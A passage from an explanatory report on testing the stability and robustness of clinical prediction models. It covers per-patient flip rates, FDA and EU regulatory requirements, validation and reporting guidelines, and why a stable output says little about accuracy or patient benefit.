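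The hospital should also count the errors among the 150 patients whose predictions are closest to the threshold. If it finds 40 there too, the flip rate is no better at detecting errors than closeness to the threshold, and the hospital can flag patients by closeness without re-running the model.

All this requires enough labelled patients. With 40 errors among 150 flagged patients, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 20% to 34%. With 8 errors among 30, it runs from about 12% to 46%. The hospital should choose the cut-off using one group of patients and confirm it on another.

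A cut-off chosen at one hospital may not work at another. When Chapagai and colleagues applied decision thresholds from the training hospital to X-rays from Stanford, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, although it still ranked patients well. A hospital can compute flip rates from its first day with a model because the stability check needs no diagnoses, but it cannot know how many errors a given cut-off will catch until it has collected enough diagnoses of its own.

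## What regulators and validation guidelines ask for

Regulators mainly want evidence that a model is accurate for patients whose true diagnoses the manufacturer has established, which a local stability check cannot provide. They also want to know whether the output stays consistent when staff repeat a measurement or the input data change in foreseeable ways, and a stability check can supply part of that evidence.

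Manufacturers must comply with laws such as the European Union's regulations on medical devices and AI. They may depart from US guidance if they meet the underlying legal requirements another way. Reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose about a study, have no legal force, but many medical journals expect authors to follow them.

### The US guidance and its status

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold in the United States. Most manufacturers of AI devices file a 510(k) submission to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with lower risk can use the De Novo pathway, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what to include in these submissions for AI devices.

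The FDA issued this guidance as a draft on 7 January 2025, and even the final version will not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation. "Must" in the draft generally refers to existing law, such as the duty to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

The FDA has been slow to finalise the guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the guidance on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish only if resources permitted. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that finalising it had become a top priority for the following 12 months, so it was still a draft then. It may not be finished in that time, since one of the seven final documents on the priority list is left over from the year before.

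### Accuracy on new patients

Much of the advice concerns external validation, which means measuring a model's performance on patients from a site or period that the developers did not use. The FDA asks manufacturers to keep the test data separate from development and to explain why the data provide a robust external validation. Test patients should generally come from different sites than the development patients. A single site is generally not enough, and the agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers that use foreign data should explain how those patients and their care compare with those in the United States.

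The manufacturer should also process the test data the same way the finished device will, just as a stability check should run the complete program.

A good average result on the test data could be luck, so the FDA typically judges the main results by their 95% confidence intervals. The manufacturer sets a target before the study and compares the worse end of the interval with it. If the target is to detect at least 85% of cases, a model that detects 90 of 100 misses it, because its interval extends down to about 82%. A model that detects 270 of 300 has the same 90% detection rate but meets the target, because its interval starts at about 86%.

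The FDA also recommends reporting results by subgroup, because a good overall result can hide a poor one for some patients. The subgroups should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

Comparing equipment this way has the same weakness as the study of mammography systems described earlier, because each machine usually examines different patients. Simulating how one patient's image would look from another scanner avoids this problem, but it shows only whether the output changes, not which output is right.

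### Repeatability and reproducibility

Appendix C of the draft describes what the FDA calls a precision study, which is closer to a local stability check. Staff measure the same patient several times, and the manufacturer records how much the device's output varies. The study measures repeatability if the operator and device stay the same, and reproducibility if they change. Like a local stability check, it doesn't require knowing the patient's true diagnosis.

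The FDA suggests summarising the results with the standard deviation and coefficient of variation of the model's output for a patient, such as a predicted probability. Neither statistic takes the decision threshold into account. The table shows both for the two patients from the invented transfusion model, in which a haemoglobin reading has an error of 0.6 g/dL and the hospital gives iron at a risk of 20% or more.

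| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 19% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of the risk | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coefficient of variation | 24% | 29% |
| Chance that a second reading changes the decision | 44% | about 0.01% |

The man has the larger coefficient of variation because his risk is so low, but his decision is far less likely to change. A precision study would be more useful to a hospital if it also reported how often each patient's decision changed.

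The FDA accepts that precision studies aren't possible for some devices. Repeated X-rays would expose patients to too much radiation, and a monitor that tracks a changing blood pressure never measures the same true value twice. The FDA says evidence on repeatability may come from simulated data or from phantoms (objects that stand in for patients). Re-running a model on simulated measurement errors seems to qualify, but it is weaker evidence than real repeat measurements because the tester has to know the errors in advance, including those caused by slight differences in how staff position a patient.

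### Robustness to changes in the input

The validation section of the draft recommends assessing how robust the model is to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. The FDA adds in Appendix C that image classifiers may be sensitive to perturbations such as shifts, rotations, changes in light and random noise. It is particularly concerned about this in software that analyses ordinary smartphone photographs, such as skin lesion apps.

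Neither part specifies how large the changes should be or how much the output may vary, so manufacturers have to make the choices that Xian and colleagues want developers to write down before testing. Neither part mentions gradients or asks manufacturers to report how sensitive each patient's prediction is. A manufacturer could still submit such results as extra evidence, since the FDA says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs helps its reviewers interpret those outputs.

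The FDA warns that several observations of one patient are correlated, and that ignoring this can make confidence intervals too narrow. A manufacturer that submits repeated runs therefore needs to account for the correlation. Suppose a tester runs a model on 100 altered copies of each of 160 patients' records, as Dantone and colleagues did, and the decision changes in 10% of the 16,000 runs. Counting every run as a separate case gives a confidence interval of 9.5% to 10.5%. But if the decision changed in all 100 runs for 16 patients and in none for the rest, the result should be counted as 16 patients out of 160, and the interval is about 6% to 16%.

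### Withheld predictions and sensitivity maps

Some devices reject poor-quality inputs before the model analyses them. The FDA warns that the rejected inputs may be difficult cases rather than poor-quality ones. In its example, two skin disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs. That app would appear more accurate because its results would leave out many hard cases.

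A manufacturer could create the same illusion by withholding unstable predictions. In the earlier example, the model was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, or 90%. If the manufacturer withholds the 150 predictions with a flip rate of at least 10%, the model is right about 790 of the remaining 850, or 93%. The FDA recommends reporting the number of rejected inputs and repeating the analysis as if the model had got all of them wrong. Treating the withheld predictions the same way gives an accuracy of 790 out of 1,000, or 79%. This method is deliberately harsh, since the model was right about 110 of the 150, but it stops a manufacturer from improving its results by withholding predictions.

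The FDA also accepts that visual explanations of how a model reached its output can help users, but warns that badly designed ones could significantly mislead them. It asks manufacturers to validate these explanations. A map of the pixels a model is most sensitive to would probably need such testing before clinicians saw it, because they could easily mistake it for a map of the disease.

### Attacks and monitoring

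The draft covers deliberately harmful inputs under cybersecurity. The FDA describes "model evasion", in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. It suggests countering this with strict input checks and adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered in this way. It also asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy that this training causes.

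The minimum tests on the FDA's list are penetration testing, which tries to break into the system, and malformed input testing, which feeds it broken data, such as a lactate value that contains letters. Neither checks whether a small, plausible change to the input can reverse a diagnosis. A manufacturer worried about evasion would have to add an attack search or a certified bound.

The FDA suggests monitoring a device's performance after release, along with possible causes of decline, such as new types of patient, shifts in the input data and missing values. It generally does not require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices, but it may make one a condition of premarket approval. Flip rates could also be useful to monitor because a hospital can track them without waiting for diagnoses. A sudden rise might mean that more patients are close to the threshold, or that a new analyser is noisier,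 if the hospital has updated its estimate of the measurement error. It would not show whether the model had become less accurate.

### Repeating the checks after an update

A manufacturer that retrains its model on new data after release may need a new submission if the device changes significantly. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can plan for such changes. This guidance is final but, like the draft, not binding. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a manufacturer can make the changes covered by its plan without a new application for each one, but some other changes still need one.

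A change control plan sets out the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer therefore has to choose its tests and passing criteria before it retrains the model. To test stability, it could specify the perturbations, the tolerance and a fixed set of patient records for comparing the old and new versions.

Stability results for the old version do not carry over to the new one, as the earlier comparison of 15 trained copies of a patient-record model suggested. Suppose retraining leaves a patient's risk of transfusion at 12%, but the logit now falls by 0.8 instead of 0.5 for each extra g/dL of haemoglobin. With a measurement error of 0.6 g/dL and a threshold of 20%, her flip rate rises from about 2% to about 10%. A test of average accuracy could miss this change if most patients stay on the same side of the threshold.

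The FDA's January 2025 draft also asks manufacturers, before the first release, to identify any differences between the version they tested and the version they will release, and to assess how those differences affect safety and effectiveness.

### Device law already in force in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers most diagnostic software, and a companion regulation covers tests on samples such as blood, including some of the software that interprets them. Both are binding. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. It also requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose.

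These requirements predate the EU's AI Act and do not describe a test for AI models. Repeatability can be read narrowly to mean that a model returns the same output for identical input. A frozen model usually meets that standard, and could do so even if a second blood sample from the same patient would reverse its decision. The FDA's definition is more useful because it refers to repeated measurements of the patient.

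### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. The duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the manufacturer, rather than on the hospital that buys the device.

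Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail.

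A wrong haemoglobin reading from a connected analyser appears to count as an error arising outside the AI system, so a local stability check is relevant to Article 15. Passing the check would not be enough to comply, because the article also covers faults such as a lost network connection. Providers can handle some of these faults with backups, which are unrelated to the model's sensitivity.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) objects that the Act leaves robustness undefined. Article 15 does not specify how large an error a model should withstand, how to measure robustness or what counts as a pass. For the woman with a haemoglobin of 12.4 g/dL, a drop of 0.13 g/dL is enough to reverse the decision about iron. A manufacturer that tested only rounding errors of 0.05 g/dL would call her prediction robust, while one that tested a normal measurement error of 0.6 g/dL would not. Both could argue that they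 had tested robustness at an appropriate level.

The vague wording has a reasonable defence. The Act covers products as different as lifts, toys and diagnostic software, and no single limit would suit even both a blood test and a chest X-ray. EU product law usually states the goal and leaves the technical detail to standards, which experts can revise more easily than legislation. This defence depends on the standards being available, and so far they have been late.

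### The new dates and the missing standards

Under the original AI Act, the duties for AI in medical devices would have applied from 2 August 2027. EU negotiators agreed on a delay in May 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

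Many devices will be exempt even after August 2028. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a type and model before that date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A hospital that buys an AI device in 2029 therefore cannot assume that the manufacturer was required to comply with Article 15.

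In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. Makers of medical devices will therefore have to follow both the AI Act and device law, although they can combine much of the paperwork, such as their quality management systems.

The European Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where device law already provides equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties are affected. Whether it can limit Article 15's robustness requirement could depend on whether the Medical Device Regulation's repeatability requirement protects patients as well.

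A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard the EU recognises as a way to meet a law, is presumed to comply with that law. The European Parliament and Council said they moved the dates partly because standards were late and manufacturers would otherwise have faced much higher costs. They also told the Commission to request standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together. These joint standards should build on the harmonised standards for each law, so delays to the AI Act standards could delay them too.

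Until suitable standards exist, a manufacturer has to justify its own perturbations and tolerances, for example with records of measurement error.

### What FUTURE-AI and the international principles recommend

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the FDA and the European Commission, published ten non-binding principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They include using test data that are independent of the training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, monitoring models after release, and assessing how well clinicians perform with the AI, which the FDA's draft also recommends. The principles are too general to specify a perturbation test, but a test with realistic measurement errors would fit the principle on clinically relevant conditions.

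The FUTURE-AI guideline (Lekadir et al., 2025) contains 30 recommendations for trustworthy AI in healthcare, agreed on by an international group of 117 experts. Three of the recommendations concern robustness. Under these, developers should first list the ways real data may vary, such as differences between machines, hospitals, patients and the clinicians who take measurements. They should then train the model on data that reflect this variation, and evaluate it with stress tests and repeatability tests. If the results are poor, they should try to improve the model, for example by training it on a wider range of altered data.

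The FUTURE-AI guideline comes closest to recommending the methods in the earlier sections. A tester could turn each source of variation it lists into a perturbation and calculate a flip rate for it. FUTURE-AI does not set the size of the perturbations or an acceptable flip rate, so two developers could both follow it and get results that can't be compared. It is also voluntary, and a regulator need not accept a test just because the guideline recommends it.

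### What the reporting guidelines leave out

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist of 27 items for papers that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. It asks researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and to say how users should handle poor-quality or missing inputs. None of the items covers how much a prediction changes when a patient's inputs change slightly.

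One TRIPOD+AI item asks researchers to give enough detail about the model, such as its formula or code, for others to make predictions for new patients. With that detail, readers can test the model's sensitivity by changing an input slightly, for example from 12.4 to 12.0, and comparing the two predictions. The paper would also need to report the measurement error of each input so that readers could choose realistic changes.

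PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of prediction model studies. It covers the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Its questions help a reader decide whether to believe a reported accuracy, but they do not cover whether a patient's prediction would stay much the same if a measurement were repeated. A study could therefore get the best possible rating even if its model was highly sensitive to noise. This is more a limit of scope than a flaw, because a study can estimate a model's average accuracy without bias even when the model is unstable.

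DECIDE-AI (2022), which the FDA lists among its resources, is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of an AI system in real care. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers should report how clinicians used the system, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. An unstable prediction might appear in such a report if a patient had two blood tests and the advice changed between them. Most patients would have only one test, so nobody would notice the instability. Running the local check on every participant would find these cases, and the researchers could then see how clinicians acted on them.

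### Matching the requirements to the evidence

The table sets each main request beside what a local stability check could and could not contribute.

| Request | Legal force | Evidence a local check could supply | Evidence it could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on independent patients from other sites (FDA) | Draft guidance, non-binding | None | Sensitivity, specificity or average error against true diagnoses or values |
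| Results by subgroup and equipment (FDA) | Draft guidance, non-binding | Flip rates for each subgroup or type of equipment | Whether the model is wrong more often in one subgroup |
| Repeatability and reproducibility (FDA) | Draft guidance, non-binding | The expected variation from known measurement errors | The variation when staff really repeat the measurement |
| Robustness to foreseeable input changes (FDA) | Draft guidance, non-binding | The effect of each change tested | The effect of changes that nobody thought to test |
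| Testing of planned updates (FDA) | Final guidance, non-binding | Flip rates for the same patients before and after | Whether the new version is more accurate |
| Repeatability, precision and performance (Medical Device Regulation) | Binding now | Sensitivity to small measurement errors | Clinical performance in the intended patients |
| Appropriate accuracy and robustness (AI Act, Article 15) | Binding from 2 August 2028, with exemptions for existing designs | Resilience to small input errors | Accuracy, or resilience to wider system faults |
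| Resistance to attacks (AI Act, Article 15) | Binding from 2 August 2028, with the same exemptions | Damaging inputs that a search finds, or a certified bound within a stated range | Protection against tampering with the training data or swapping a patient's scan |
| Stress and repeatability tests (FUTURE-AI) | Voluntary recommendation | Flip rates under each listed source of variation | Proof that the list is complete |
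| Performance with confidence intervals (TRIPOD+AI) | Reporting advice | An additional result on stability | The performance figures themselves |
| Low risk of bias (PROBAST+AI) | Appraisal advice | None | Sound selection of patients, outcomes and analysis |
| Errors and use in early clinical studies (DECIDE-AI) | Reporting advice | A list of patients whose predictions are unstable | How clinicians responded, and whether patients came to harm |

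## What a stable output does not show about clinical performance

A model that gives every patient the same answer has a gradient of zero and passes every local stability check. If 7.7% of the women who give birth at a hospital bleed heavily, a model that predicts a 7.7% risk for each of them is right on average, but it is no use for deciding who needs blood on standby.

Real models can come close to this. The hospital readmission model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested had the lowest flip rate of the seven but ranked patients least accurately. Its area under the curve also differed by 0.262 between the subgroups it ranked most and least accurately, and in some subgroups the ranking was close to random. This comparison exaggerates the real differences when some subgroups are small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.110.

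### Too little response to a sick patient

A good model has to be sensitive to some changes. If a patient's breathing becomes dangerously fast, the predicted risk of death should rise. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of response in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*.

The researchers trained models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data. They then changed one or more measurements to dangerous values in the records of a few survivors with healthy vital signs, creating 177,507 test cases. They labelled cases with measurements in a critical range as deaths, and counted a model as correct if its predicted risk was above its alert threshold, about 22%. The table shows results for logistic regression and two LSTMs, which are neural networks designed for data recorded over time. The "channel-wise"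 version processes each measurement separately before combining them.

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement critical | 37.7% correct | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several measurements critical | 6.2% correct | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Measurements getting steadily worse | 4 of 12 cases | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Some predictions are hard to defend. When body temperature fell below 34 °C, the channel-wise network's predicted risk stayed between 1% and 8%. It predicted a 58% risk for a patient who scored 12 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where lower scores mean a deeper loss of consciousness. When only the patient's movement response worsened, lowering the score to 10, the predicted risk fell to 1%.

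The percentages in the table are less reliable, because they depend on labels that may be wrong. Someone with one dangerous vital sign and otherwise healthy measurements does not necessarily have a 22% risk of dying, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. The problem is clearer in a second experiment, on five-year survival from breast cancer. Pias and colleagues labelled all cases with grade 4 tumours as deaths and expected the model to predict a survival chance below 71%. But 79% of the patients with grade 4 tumours in their dataset survived (2,362 of 3,002). A model that predicted 79% for each of these patients would match their actual survival rate but fail every one of these tests.

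Checking only the direction of the change avoids this problem. In one test, six measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, were dangerously high. Whatever the patient's true risk, it should be higher than when he was healthy. The predicted risk rose in more than 90% of these cases with the channel-wise network and in two-thirds with the other LSTM, but it fell in every case with logistic regression. Logistic regression can respond to a measurement in only one direction, so if a low temperature raises the predicted risk, a high one has to lower it.

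A local check on a patient with a normal temperature would not reveal whether a model accounts for dangerous temperatures. Both high and low temperatures are dangerous, so a correct risk curve is U-shaped and nearly flat at the bottom. Suppose one model adds $0.2(T-37)^2$ to its logit for a temperature of $T$ °C, and another ignores temperature. For a patient at 37 °C, a measurement error of 0.2 °C changes the first model's logit by only 0.008, so both models look stable. At 33 °C, the first model adds 3.2 to its logit, while the second still adds nothing.

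Testing whether a model responds when it should therefore takes larger changes:

1. Ask clinicians for a change that should clearly raise or lower the risk, and write down the expected direction and the smallest acceptable response.
2. Make the change in a patient's record, and adjust related values so that the record could belong to a real patient.
3. Run the model at several points along the way, because the output may rise at first and then fall.
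4. Repeat this for other patients, and for both high and low values of the measurement.

The tester could lower the woman's haemoglobin from 12.4 to 8.0 g/dL, which raises the invented model's predicted risk of transfusion from 19% to 68%. A model that didn't use haemoglobin would still predict 19%, so it would pass the stability check but fail this one.

Developers need to test both whether a model's output stays stable under small input perturbations and whether it responds to changes in a patient's condition, because improving one can worsen the other. Pias and colleagues warn that training a model to have a low Lipschitz constant may make it even less responsive to changes in the patient's condition.

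### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also respond consistently to a shortcut, a feature that has nothing to do with the disease. Pias and colleagues cite a melanoma classifier that gave too much weight to surgical markings on the skin.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, and the machine prints "PORTABLE" in the corner of each image. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a portable X-ray, and 120 of them have pneumonia, compared with 40 of the other 800. A model that predicts pneumonia only when the word appears would detect 75% of the pneumonias and clear 90% of the patients without pneumonia. At a second hospital, which uses portable machines for a random fifth of patients, the same model would detect 20% and clear 80%, which is no better than guessing. Slight noise, blur or brightening leaves the word legible, so the flip rate is zero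 at both hospitals.

A tester can check whether a model is using a word in the image as a shortcut by erasing the word from one patient's image, or pasting it onto another's, and seeing whether the output changes, but someone has to suspect that the model relies on that word before they can test for it.

Laboratory data can mislead in a similar way. One of the diabetes models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested had an area under the curve of 0.964 and passed their stability test. Its inputs included HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model in use might not have this result before the diagnosis. The 0.964 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would find diabetes in people who have not yet been tested.

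Developers can also choose the wrong outcome to predict. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a widely used risk score that was meant to find patients who needed extra care but predicted their healthcare spending instead. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their care, and the score directed them away from the extra-care programme. A local check could not have found this problem, because it only compares the score before and after small changes to the input.

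### Different patients

A model's accuracy can differ between hospitals even though its gradient for a given set of inputs does not. Models for postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth) show how large the difference in accuracy can be. Developers trained them on US records from 2002 to 2008, using information available when a woman was admitted in labour. *External Validation of Postpartum Hemorrhage Prediction Models Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Meyer, Carver and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best of these models had an area under the curve of 0.93 in the original data.

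*External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage* (2025) tested the approach on 87,662 deliveries at eight hospitals in the northeastern United States between 2015 and 2024. The area under the curve was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.61), which means that when one woman bled heavily and another did not, the model gave the first a higher risk only 60% of the time.

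The researchers then trained a new model with the same inputs on data from their own hospitals, and its area under the curve was 0.75. The inputs were therefore still informative, but the original model no longer combined them well. However, the new model overestimated risk and was tested in the same health system that supplied its training data, so it too might do worse elsewhere.

One possible reason for the fall is that hospitals have changed how they record blood loss. Meyer and colleagues note that the original data relied on staff estimates, whereas many hospitals now measure it. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the 2025 study also used estimated blood loss, or a transfusion within 24 hours, to define haemorrhage. A local check could not have detected the fall, whatever its cause.

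An earlier case involved a sepsis detection model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Bellibatlu and colleagues recount that an independent validation in 2021 found an area under the curve of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised it.

Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) proposes warning doctors when a patient's image is an outlier compared with the images used to train and test the AI. Other software would check for this before the AI analyses the image. The doctor could then decide not to use the AI, get its answer checked, or trust it less. The check would cover differences between scanners and technicians as well as between patients.

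This comparison needs the training and test images, which a local check does not need. Paragon suggests that the manufacturer or a specialist company could run the comparison and keep the images private, but a hospital could then use the method only if the manufacturer took part. The method is still an idea. Paragon accepts that an outlier is not necessarily a failure, and that someone still has to find out how different an image must be to justify a warning. Pias and colleagues raise a related concern that a strict threshold for detecting unusual patients may flag too many for staff to examine.

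A model's prediction can also be wrong for a patient who resembles those in its training data. A woman giving birth in 2024 could have the same recorded inputs as one in 2005 but a different risk of bleeding, because care has changed. Comparing inputs can't reveal a change in how they relate to the outcome.

### Different training runs

The hospital's copy of a model is one of many that the same training process could have produced. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume trained each of several models 100 times and compared the predictions for the same 10,000 test patients. In one version, they drew a new training sample each time, and in the other, they changed only the random seed, which sets a neural network's starting values and the order in which the training data is used.

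The patients were simulated, so each one's true risk was known. For patients with a true risk of 40–50%, the table shows the average width of the range that contains the middle 95% of each patient's 100 predictions.

| Model | Training patients | New sample each time | Same sample, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 500 | 26.0 points | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random-order fitting | 500 | 24.0 points | 8.3 points |
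| Two-layer neural network | 500 | 49.1 points | 13.7 points |
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 5,000 | 8.1 points | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random-order fitting | 5,000 | 11.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Two-layer neural network | 5,000 | 15.4 points | 9.3 points |

With 500 training patients, the network's prediction for one person typically varied over about 14 percentage points when only the random seed changed. This variation was not visible in the average results, because every model classified 72–74% of patients correctly.

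Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as "comparable" to that of a new training sample. In their figures for the two-layer network, however, the seed produced only 28% as much variation as a new sample with 500 training patients, and 60% as much with 5,000. The two effects were closest for logistic regression with random-order fitting, at 10.5 points for the seed and 11.4 for a new sample. This kind of logistic regression has a single best solution, so the variation probably arises because the fitting method stops at slightly different points around it. The standard fitting method removes that variation completely.

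Increasing the training data from 500 to 5,000 patients reduced the network's variation between samples by about 69%, but its variation between seeds by only 32%.

The study also used real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, with a decision threshold of 7%. The neural network's predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but much of the variation was among patients with risks far above 7%, where it did not change the decision.

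A local check examines one trained copy of a model, so it cannot measure how much the output varies between copies trained with different random seeds. The developer can measure this by retraining the model, and a hospital can ask for the results. But agreement between copies is not evidence of accuracy, since standard logistic regression gives the same answer with every seed even when that answer is wrong.

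### No evidence that patients benefit

Even a stable and accurate model may not help anyone. Suppose the transfusion model correctly identifies 1,000 patients with a 30% risk, so 300 would need a transfusion if none received iron. If iron prevents a fifth of these transfusions and every patient gets it, 60 patients avoid one. If doctors follow the advice for only half the patients, the number falls to 30. If the operations take place before the iron can work, no one avoids a transfusion. The model's predictions and flip rates are the same in all three situations.

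In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of benefit for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature for the devices' names together with outcomes such as death and readmission, and collected the trial registrations linked from the FDA's summaries.

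They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Twelve devices had results posted on the trial registry, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life, and having such a trial does not mean that the device improved that outcome.

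The true number is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies, manufacturers' unpublished work, and trials that the FDA summaries did not link to. They found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, which looks low. Other reviews found somewhat different numbers but a similar pattern:

- *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) reports a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of devices, an analysis of existing patient data for 68.6%, and no clinical testing for 22.8%.
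- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts six randomised trials among 691 devices. Of the 305 devices with a stated method of data collection, 83% relied on existing data alone.

If software measures the size of an organ, and doctors already know how to use that measurement to help patients, evidence that it measures accurately may be enough without a trial that counts deaths. The case for an outcome trial is stronger when the model recommends a treatment or changes who gets one. The review by Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it does not show that AI devices are worse tested than others.

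### From bench test to randomised trial

Developers can fill these gaps in stages, and most of the stages come before the model can affect anyone's care.

| Study | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test | Developers run the model on stored data and altered copies of them | Does the software work, and does its output change only when it should? |
| External validation | Researchers compare predictions with known outcomes from other sites or periods | Is the model accurate for patients unlike those in its training data? |
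| Silent trial | The model runs on current patients, but clinicians do not see its output | Does it work with live data, and how many alerts would it raise? |
| Reader study | Clinicians assess the same cases with and without the model's output | Does the output improve their decisions? |
| Randomised trial | Chance determines which patients or wards get care with the model | Do patients do better? |

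Local stability checks belong in the first stage, along with the response tests described above. A hospital can repeat them during a silent trial, where the inputs include the gaps, delays and odd codes in its own records.

*Development and Validation of an Automated, Real-Time Predictive Model for Postpartum Hemorrhage* includes a step much like a silent trial. The developers built a new haemorrhage model from 16,862 patients, programmed it into the hospital's record system, and tested it on 928 patients over about three months. If 1.4% of those patients bled heavily, as in the development data, that would be only about 13 people. A test of that size can show whether the data reach the model correctly, but it gives only a rough estimate of accuracy.

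A reader study can show that doctors make better decisions with the model's help, but these doctors usually know they are taking part in a test and have no other patients to look after at the same time. Only a randomised trial directly compares patient outcomes with and without the model.

Such trials have to be large. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose at least 500 patients for a first study in real care and at least 2,000 for a trial of patient outcomes. Even 2,000 may be too few. If using a haemorrhage model reduced heavy bleeding from 8% of births to 6%, a trial would need about 5,100 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out that the developer may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends.

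### Why local checks are still worth running

Local checks take very little time by comparison. On an ordinary computer, one of the models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested took 1.4 milliseconds to process 2,000 patients. At that speed, running it on 1,000 altered copies of every patient's record would take less than two seconds. The haemorrhage validation needed nine years of births with recorded outcomes.

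Perturbation checks can also find faults that an accuracy test misses. The same model ranked its synthetic patients very well but failed the stability test. A developer who finds such a fault in testing can fix it before the model influences anyone's treatment.

If repeat readings never reverse a model's decisions, its error rate could still be anything from zero to 100%. Reversals do set a minimum error rate, even when no patient's true diagnosis is known. If two readings from the same patient lead to opposite decisions, one of those decisions must be wrong. So if a realistic repeat reading reverses the decision for 10% of patients, at least 5% of all the decisions are wrong.
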